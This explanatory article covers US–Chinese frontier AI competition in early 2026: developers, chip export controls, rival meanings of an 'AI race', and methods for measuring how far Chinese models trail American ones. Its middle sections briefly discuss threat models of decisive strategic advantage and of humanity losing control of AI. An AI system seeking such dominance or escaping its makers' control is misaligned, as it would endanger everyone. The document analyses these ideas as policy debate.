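# Competition between US and Chinese frontier AI developers and the narrative of a race in early 2026

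## The developers, the chips and the rules at the start of 2026

Most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models come from companies in the United States and China. They are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the highest level of general capability. By the start of 2026, company heads, officials and members of Congress in Washington routinely described the work of American and Chinese frontier developers as a race that one country would win. They used this race narrative in arguments about regulation, public spending and trade, above all the sale of American-designed AI chips to China, which the US government has restricted since October 2022.

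### The companies

OpenAI, in San Francisco, set off the current boom when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It sells subscriptions to individuals and workplaces, charges other companies to build its models into their software, and has more recently added advertising. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $2 billion in 2023.

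Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, whose Claude models sell mainly to businesses and programmers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $380 billion and reported run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $14 billion. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models, which Google builds into products that people already use. Google can pay for this work with revenue from search advertising and cloud computing.

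All three companies keep the weights of their best models private. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds; a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, modify it and keep using it whatever its maker later decides. Customers can use a closed model only through the maker's app or an API, which lets other software send requests, usually for a fee based on the amount of text. But OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Google publishes some open models alongside Gemini. Users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, downloaded Google's open models 418 million times between January and mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

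In China, publishing the weights was closer to the norm. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad because of its R1 model of January 2025, belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, paid for the research out of the fund's earnings. DeepSeek charged for its API but kept cutting prices, and the newsletter Interconnected considered its lack of a business model an advantage because no investor was waiting for a return. But in April 2026, Liu, Yang and Osawa reported in *China’s DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation* that the company was looking for outside capital. The internet group Tencent and China's national AI fund invested in the round that followed, according to the research firm Sacra.

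Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models. It releases the weights of most of them for free and hopes to earn the money back when companies rent its servers to run AI. Its managers have disagreed about this approach. Alibaba kept the weights of its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed, and in the spring of 2026 it was again reserving its leading models for cloud customers. A person familiar with its strategy complained that spring that the Qwen team's focus on open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business", according to the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*. By August the company had published the weights of a new flagship model, a move that *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as a strategic shift.

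The other three are start-ups. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, sells subscriptions and API access. It published the weights of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and a $500 million funding round at the end of 2025 valued it at $4.3 billion (TechNode, 2025). Moonshot says its paying users worldwide grew fourfold after K2.5 came out (KrASIA, *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*).

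Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In January 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong and became the first company of its kind in the world to go public, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. It publishes the weights of its main GLM models, but about 85% of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers. Many of these customers are companies and public bodies that want to keep their data on their own premises. Zhipu's total revenue that year was 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million), and it spent seven times as much on research and development.

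MiniMax listed a day after Zhipu and has a quite different business. Its best-known products are Talkie, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and Hailuo AI, which generates video. According to MiniMax's draft prospectus, consumer apps brought in 71% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and API and enterprise services brought in the rest. It too has published model weights, including those for M1.

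MiniMax's total revenue for those nine months was $53 million, about what OpenAI took in every day at its 2025 rate. The start-ups' accounts understate what Chinese companies can spend, because Alibaba, like Google, has a large existing business to draw on, as does ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains its own models. Even so, the difference in money was very large, and the industry spends most of its money on chips.

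### Why the chips matter

To train a language model, a developer has it predict the next token (a fragment of text), measures the error, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The work is nearly all multiplication of large tables of numbers, and many of the multiplications can run at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) are good at this, and the chips in AI data centres descend from them.

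A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A good recent chip sustains perhaps 400 trillion operations a second, so one chip would need more than 470 years. Ten thousand chips would need about 17 days if they exchanged results quickly enough to work as one machine. This is why developers care about the speed of the links between chips as well as the speed of each chip.

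Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, places different demands on a chip than training does. For every token of an answer, the chip has to fetch weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip with modest computing speed and fast memory can therefore be poor for training but still useful for serving customers.

Friar calls processing power, or compute, "the scarcest resource in AI" and reports that OpenAI's supply, measured by the electricity it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, almost exactly in step with revenue. Friar concludes that more compute would have brought in more customers. That is plausible, although compute and revenue would also rise together if OpenAI bought capacity as demand appeared.

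Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and its rival AMD designs most of the rest. Neither owns a factory that can make them, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only firm that builds the most advanced type. The chips' fast memory comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. In China, Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them without ASML's most advanced machines. The United States has influence over Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so it can restrict much of the world's supply.

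### What an export licence is

An export licence is official permission to send a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which products need one. Its authority extends to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so its rules can cover chips made in Taiwan. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. According to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*, Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, when US officials alleged that it was working with China's military.

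BIS and other departments review each licence application under a published standard. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows why its sale deserves an exception, which few try to do. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way and weigh the buyer, the product and the intended use. They can still refuse the licence or attach conditions to it.

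In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Exporters still need a licence, but the change can open the Chinese market to them. The bureau forecasts roughly 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

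### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the online AI publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race to that time. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

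Congress had meanwhile set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report in 2021, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in military spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking equipment. Transformer stresses how many of the commissioners came from industry and argues that the race story served the companies that told it. It grants that some of the story's advocates had legitimate concerns. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder paid for some of the think-tank work that shaped the controls.

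Some of the same people then went into government. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, was among a small group of officials and researchers behind the first broad chip controls, which BIS issued in October 2022. The controls required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. They also covered the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, exceeded both limits.

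Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which it could still sell to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits so that slower links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed much more slowly but kept fast memory, so it suited inference. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to fast memory sold separately and to more chipmaking equipment.

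US export policy changed direction several times in 2025. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set chip quotas for most of the world and, for the first time, controlled the export of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, a restriction Biden had not imposed, which cost Nvidia several billion dollars in unsold stock. In May it announced that it would withdraw the Biden rule, days before companies had to comply. By August it had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the US government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

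The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, made their own copies of language-model projects around the dates of major US policy moves. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones, and the gap was widest around the chip controls. They favour the explanation that a model people can run and alter locally is worth more when foreign supplies are uncertain. However, the evidence is based on timing, and Chinese official policy had favoured open source since at least 2015, well before the first broad controls.

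### The offices in Washington

BIS, under Jeffrey Kessler, writes and enforces the chip rules, but the White House sets their direction. At the start of 2026, the president's best-known AI adviser was David Sacks, a technology investor informally called the AI czar, who has since left the post. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also advised the White House on AI policy. The two most important congressional committees for AI competition with China are both in the House of Representatives. The Select Committee on China, created in 2023, investigates and publishes reports but cannot send bills to the floor. The Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls and can send bills to the floor.

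The competition has changed too much since early 2026 for that period to be a guide to the present. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence in July. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than the company had expected from a whole year at its February rate. In late November, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) still described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but with dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

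## What people mean by an AI race, and the argument for winning it

People who talk about an AI race may mean any of four contests, and a country could win one without winning the others. One is to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Another is to get most of the world to use the country's chips and models. The other two are to put AI to work fastest in the economy and in the armed forces.

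Officials tend to combine different meanings of the race. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), its main statement of AI policy, the White House compares the contest to the space race, which had a clear end point in the moon landing. It also predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards, and it calls slow adoption the real bottleneck.

### Four contests

Only the race to AGI has anything like a finish line, and even there people could argue about whether a given system had crossed it. Those who believe in this race think the winner could stay ahead for good. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and, according to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration after ChatGPT came out. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according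 to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a critique of the idea.

For the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, winning instead means that most of the world uses the American "stack" of chips, models and applications. He told an interviewer that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Customers can always switch, so no country can win this race permanently. Market share is also hard to calculate. The American coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which is a success for the United States in applications and for China in models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* measures each layer of the stack separately for this kind of reason, and warns that the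 metrics keep shifting.

Others see the race as a contest over how widely AI is used within each country. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that a country gains more from spreading nearly-the-best models through its factories, hospitals and public services than from owning the best one. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who makes the same case about earlier technologies. The winner of this race would have higher productivity, but the race would have no end point. Klaassen and McDonald think China may be years ahead, and cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Their evidence on use is weaker. They report that 40% of American and European firms have built AI into their work but give no matching figure for China, and they count industrial robots, many of which have little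 to do with recent AI.

The military contest is about fielding AI quickly. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) that "this transformation is a race". The same memo, quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, predicts a race "for the foreseeable future" and treats adoption rates and the time it takes to update systems as decisive. A lead in models may matter little here. Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive work. Graylin also cites reports that planners of the recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

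### Two essays from 2024

*Machines of Loving Grace* is one of two essays that gave the race to AGI its best-known form. In it, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. In Transformer's summary, the allies would scale up AI quickly while keeping crucial chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and confront those that refused with a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet Union fell.

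Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published *Situational Awareness* a few months earlier. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will decide which country dominates the world. He wants the United States to develop it first, with a comfortable lead, and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. Aschenbrenner soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy, so he stands to profit if part of his forecast is right.

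Amodei restated his position twice in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* later in the year. He now calls the entente a "global coalition" whose members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and reject AI-powered repression. He also now stresses that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

The argument in all these essays depends on five premises: that AGI is near, that the first to reach it gains a decisive advantage, that China is trying to get there first, that a Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one, and that moving fast while denying China chips improves the odds.

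### How near AGI is

Amodei's case for the first premise relies on scaling laws, the observation that models become predictably more capable as developers use more compute. If these hold for another year or two, he expects the result will probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He points out that four years earlier models could hardly program, and that they now produce more than half of the leading AI companies' code. At Anthropic the share had already reached 90% in January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

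Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The claim that it has been proven wrong is harder to defend now that AI systems do so much AI research, but slower forecasts are still respectable. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues add that expected timelines have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

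The case for denying China frontier chips is much weaker if AGI is twenty years away than if it is three. Amodei puts China several years behind in making these chips in quantity and expects the critical period to fall within those years. If AGI takes twenty years, China will have time to build the chips itself.

### Whether first place would be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI is supposed to provide such a lead. AI systems would take over AI research, so the leader would improve faster than its rivals. It would use the better systems to invent weapons and run factories, and could eventually disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

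Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because a century of military progress might then fit into less than a decade.

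The size of the advantage a lead gives depends on how fast progress runs. If it runs ten times faster than normal, a two-year lead equals roughly 20 years of ordinary progress, about the Gulf War gap, while a six-month lead equals only five. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, put China three to six months behind (TweakTown, *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*). To turn a lead of that size into a 20-year gap, progress would have to run 40 to 80 times faster than normal, unless the leader also pulled further ahead along the way. Aschenbrenner considers that possible, since a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly better ones, but it is a much stronger claim than that AGI is coming soon.

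Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not lost everything. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome this too, with sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and defences that shoot down the rest. Amodei says only that nobody can be sure deterrence would hold. He also worries about a takeover through surveillance and propaganda in which no single moment would clearly justify a nuclear response. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat attacks on nuclear forces even if a superintelligence planned them, while others expect spies to make any lead short-lived, as Rendall and colleagues report.

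Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, but that is longer than Aschenbrenner thinks the winner of an AI race would need. It is more telling that the United States did not use those years to disarm the Soviet Union. Graylin's better argument is that the winner's advantage might fade within weeks or months unless it was willing to launch an all-out surprise attack with an untested system.

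Graylin also observes that the most popular model among Cursor's users changed nearly every month in 2025. That is good evidence that no company can count on staying ahead with today's products. It is weaker evidence about the situation Amodei has in mind, in which AI, unlike the atomic bomb, speeds up the development of better versions of itself.

### China's aims, and what a Chinese victory would mean

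In 2024 Aschenbrenner advised the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), though he did not claim that China was already racing. He thought China could outbuild the United States and steal whatever else it needed. It already made chips of about the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. American laboratories were, in his view, so poorly protected that Chinese spies could take their algorithms or even the weights of a finished AGI.

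Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The argument for winning the race can still rest on a weaker premise, that a Chinese company reaches AGI for commercial reasons and the state then takes control. Graylin, who regards Chinese developers mainly as competitors of one another, concedes that Beijing can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. But if China is not racing, the United States has more time, which weakens the argument for haste.

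The case that a Chinese victory would be worse is easier to make. Amodei argues that dictators still need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He argues that AI systems that watch everyone and control the weapons would remove that limit. Aschenbrenner adds that a perfectly obedient robotic army would end the risk of coups and revolts, so a dictatorship could last forever. China already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used it against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

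But an American victory might not be safe either. After the Chinese Communist Party, Amodei worries most about democracies that are competitive in AI, and his list also includes AI companies. He notes that some democratic safeguards are already eroding and wants a complete ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He claims only that a democracy with such limits is less likely to abuse the technology than a government with few limits. That seems right, although it makes the quality of the safeguards matter as much as which country wins.

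The winning system might also be beyond anyone's control. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect a race for dominance and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast and powerful AI will become, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. If they cannot, it hardly matters which country built it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 proposal, Tegmark says the strategy goes against American security interests whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

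Amodei and Aschenbrenner also want different things from victory. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would leave the Chinese government free to use AI against its own citizens. Amodei's 2024 entente proposal aimed to end authoritarian government, but leaders who expect to lose power if they come second have a strong reason to try to win.

### Speed and chip denial

The last premise combines two measures that work differently, though they are often treated as one policy. Denying China chips slows Chinese developers, while faster development in the US moves American developers further ahead but leaves them less time to check that each new system is safe.

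Aschenbrenner wants the US to lead largely for safety. A country that is two years ahead could pause for six months at a dangerous point, or devote much of its compute to safety research, which it would not risk with a two-month lead. He has little hope for a treaty, because a country that cheated might gain an unbeatable advantage within months. Amodei concentrates on chips, which he calls the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. If he is right, denying chips to China could produce the lead Aschenbrenner wants without US developers having to move any faster.

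Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing: the United States might lose, it might provoke a war, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether. AI strength is harder to measure than numbers of missiles or planes, so each side could misjudge it. Even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". They disagree mainly over whether the United States can get far enough ahead to escape the danger.

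Graylin doubts it. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while the United States was tightening its export controls. That does not prove the controls failed, since the gap might have shrunk faster without them. Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of both the controls and a lack of capital, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Graylin accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment have held back Huawei and SMIC in the near term, but thinks they have also sped up the development of Chinese alternatives. The United States may be gaining a few years now but losing influence later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether AGI arrives in those years.

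### The argument for market share

Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the government to tighten security as AI advanced, but it loosened export controls instead, partly because leading figures in the Trump administration had a different race in mind. For Sacks, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

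This argument requires only that AI be an important ordinary technology, like mobile networks or operating systems, not that it become AGI. The country whose products everyone builds on then earns the revenue, sets the technical standards and gains influence over its customers. Demand for AI is growing everywhere, and countries that cannot buy from America will buy from China. The White House therefore wants to export complete packages of hardware, models and applications, and its Action Plan calls failure to do so "an unforced error". In its notes on the plan, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) contrasts this approach with President Biden's heavy reliance on chip restrictions. Sacks also used the argument against regulation, warning that strict American rules could hand the market to China.

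The strongest evidence for it is how widely Chinese open-weight models have spread. By Graylin's count, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 models from them. Many of those people could have been building on American models.

But it is unclear how much of this advantage would last. A company can change its language model in an afternoon if the new one works with the same software, as the monthly turnover at Cursor suggests. Replacing thousands of Nvidia chips and the programs written for them is much harder, so the argument is stronger for hardware than for models. Amodei's more basic objection is that the people who talk about spreading the American stack have never specified what the country would win. He compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison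 only works if AI will soon be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. Sacks and Krishnan are not convinced that it will be, so their disagreement with Amodei over trade is mostly a disagreement about AGI.

### The case against the word "race"

A race implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute uses the atomic bomb to show when the metaphor fits. It mattered enormously who built the bomb first in the Second World War, but much less who came second, third or fourth in the Cold War. Roggeveen concludes that "race" is the right word only if AI will be a super-weapon and the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Roggeveen quotes, prefers to say that both countries need to "win the AI future", which includes power plants, factories and companies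 that know how to use AI.

Graylin goes further and argues that the United States is playing the wrong game. He compares the competition to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. In Graylin's version, America is chasing superintelligence, the stag, while China collects hares by putting AI to practical use. The comparison assumes that one country cannot achieve superintelligence by itself, or at least not safely, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner dispute. It is harder to dispute Graylin's simpler point that the word "race" obscures how several countries can profit from AI in medicine or manufacturing at the same time.

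### Which policies follow

Chip sales to China are the clearest example of why it matters which race people mean. People who expect AGI within a few years think every advanced chip sold to China shortens America's lead when that lead matters most, while people who want market share see the same chip as a sale for Nvidia and a lost customer for Huawei. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own.

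However, wanting the world to use American technology is a reason to sell to China only if sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on it or slow their work on a rival product that they could sell elsewhere. In July 2025 the White House offered full packages only to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". For adversaries it wanted stricter enforcement of the chip controls, including ways to check where chips are.

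| Contest | Chip sales to China | Sales to other countries | Publishing model weights | Priorities at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Refuse, because chips are the main bottleneck | Share chips within a trusted coalition | Keep the strongest models secret | Protect laboratories from theft, build power and data centres, use part of the lead for safety |
| Supplying the world's AI | Can favour sales, to keep Chinese developers on American hardware | Promote the whole stack | Encourage, so that others build on American models | Light regulation, financing for exports |
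| Adopting AI fastest at home | Little bearing | Little bearing | Encourage, because companies can adapt open models and keep their data private | Safety testing, worker protection and other ways to earn public trust |
| Fielding AI fastest in the military | Refuse where the Chinese military could benefit | Equip allies | Little bearing | Faster approval and purchasing |

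## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why estimates differ

In 2026, well-informed people put the American lead at anything from a few weeks to most of a year. They were often looking at the same models but measuring them differently. Analysts can compare models' test scores or leaderboard ranks, or count the months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model reaching it (the capability lag). They can also compare downloads and use, or how much compute each country's developers have.

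Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that Chinese technology was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). When Amodei spoke that month of a lead of "many years", he meant the ability to make chips, so both men could be right.

### From points to months

The best figures for checking Hassabis's claim come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Epoch assumes that each model has one underlying level of ability and that each benchmark has its own difficulty, then estimates the values that best fit all the scores it has. This lets it compare models even if they have no benchmarks in common. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing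 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. That gives a rate for converting points into time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2, and the best American model at that point, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1. The gap was 6.9 points, so the lag was:

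6.9 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.49 years, or about six months

Dividing the same 6.9 points by 155.1 shows Kimi K2.5 trailing by 4%, but this percentage means little because the scale has no true zero. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the percentage would rise to 12% while the gap in time stayed at six months. A company that wants customers to switch to a Chinese model, or a critic who thinks the chip controls have failed, has reason to say "a few per cent", while an official who wants to show that there is still a lead to protect has reason to say "six months".

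The gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 Pro is an expensive version that does more computing for each answer. Kimi K2.5 was only a little over four months behind the ordinary GPT-5.2, which scored 153.3. The scores have margins of error of a point or two, so the gap could be a month or two longer or shorter.

Epoch AI calculates its own lag figures from dates instead of a conversion rate. It takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day on which the best American model did no better, treating scores within one point as equal. For Kimi K2.5, that day was just before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which again gives a lag of nearly six months. From 2023 to the start of 2026, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

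A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops immediately. When Hassabis spoke on 20 January, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. Kimi K2.5 passed it a week after he spoke, which shortened the lag, although "months" was accurate on both dates.

Converting points to months is only approximate, because progress is uneven. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of eight points and four months. At the average pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. But the best American score rose much faster than that between December 2025 and April 2026, gaining 6.6 points.

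### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. Its most recent results in January 2026 were for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI considered the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. How the model compared with GPT-5 depended heavily on the subject. It solved 93% of a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5, but 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

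CAISI estimates the lag with a method borrowed from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each subject. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) used this method and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old.

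On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds. It should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

The estimates of two months and eight months differ largely because they are based on different tests. Strong models get similar scores on public benchmarks that they have nearly mastered. On the competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96% and GPT-5.5 got 99%. DeepSeek's model trailed by much more on two tests whose questions are not public. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles.

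A model can score higher on public benchmarks because its developer tuned it for them or because the answers ended up in its training data. CAISI's results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, since the private tests may happen to cover things DeepSeek V4 Pro is bad at.

DeepSeek has an interest in a good result, but CAISI is not neutral either. It belongs to the department that writes the chip controls, in an administration that has promised American dominance in AI. CAISI did take precautions, choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

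CAISI's next estimate of the lag was smaller, at six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Zhipu model, released in June, performs about as well as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch's index also scores the two models almost equally, at 152.0 for GLM-5.2 and 153.3 for GPT-5.2. Zhipu itself placed the model's coding ability between two Claude models that were only one and two months old.

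### Leaderboards and percentages

Arena, formerly LMArena, rates models by people's votes rather than test scores. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then calculates ratings from the votes, much as chess federations do from games. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses these ratings to compare American and Chinese models. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that the Index's 2026 edition concludes the gap has "effectively closed", and also points out that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena.

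The percentage difference between Arena ratings can be a poor measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488, less than 3% lower. With that difference, voters should prefer the Google model about 56 times out of 100. But Kimi K3 ranked 22nd, below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so by release date China was more than nine months behind.

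The nine-month figure is hardly more reliable than the 3% figure. On Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 tied with Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model that Anthropic released in November. When both answers are good, most voters probably cannot tell which model is stronger, so Arena is better evidence of what people like than of what models can do.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks and combines the results into an index, using weights it chooses. Its data showed the best Chinese and American open-weight models converging during 2025. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates that 58% of the weight goes to agentic tasks and short coding problems, and considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability.

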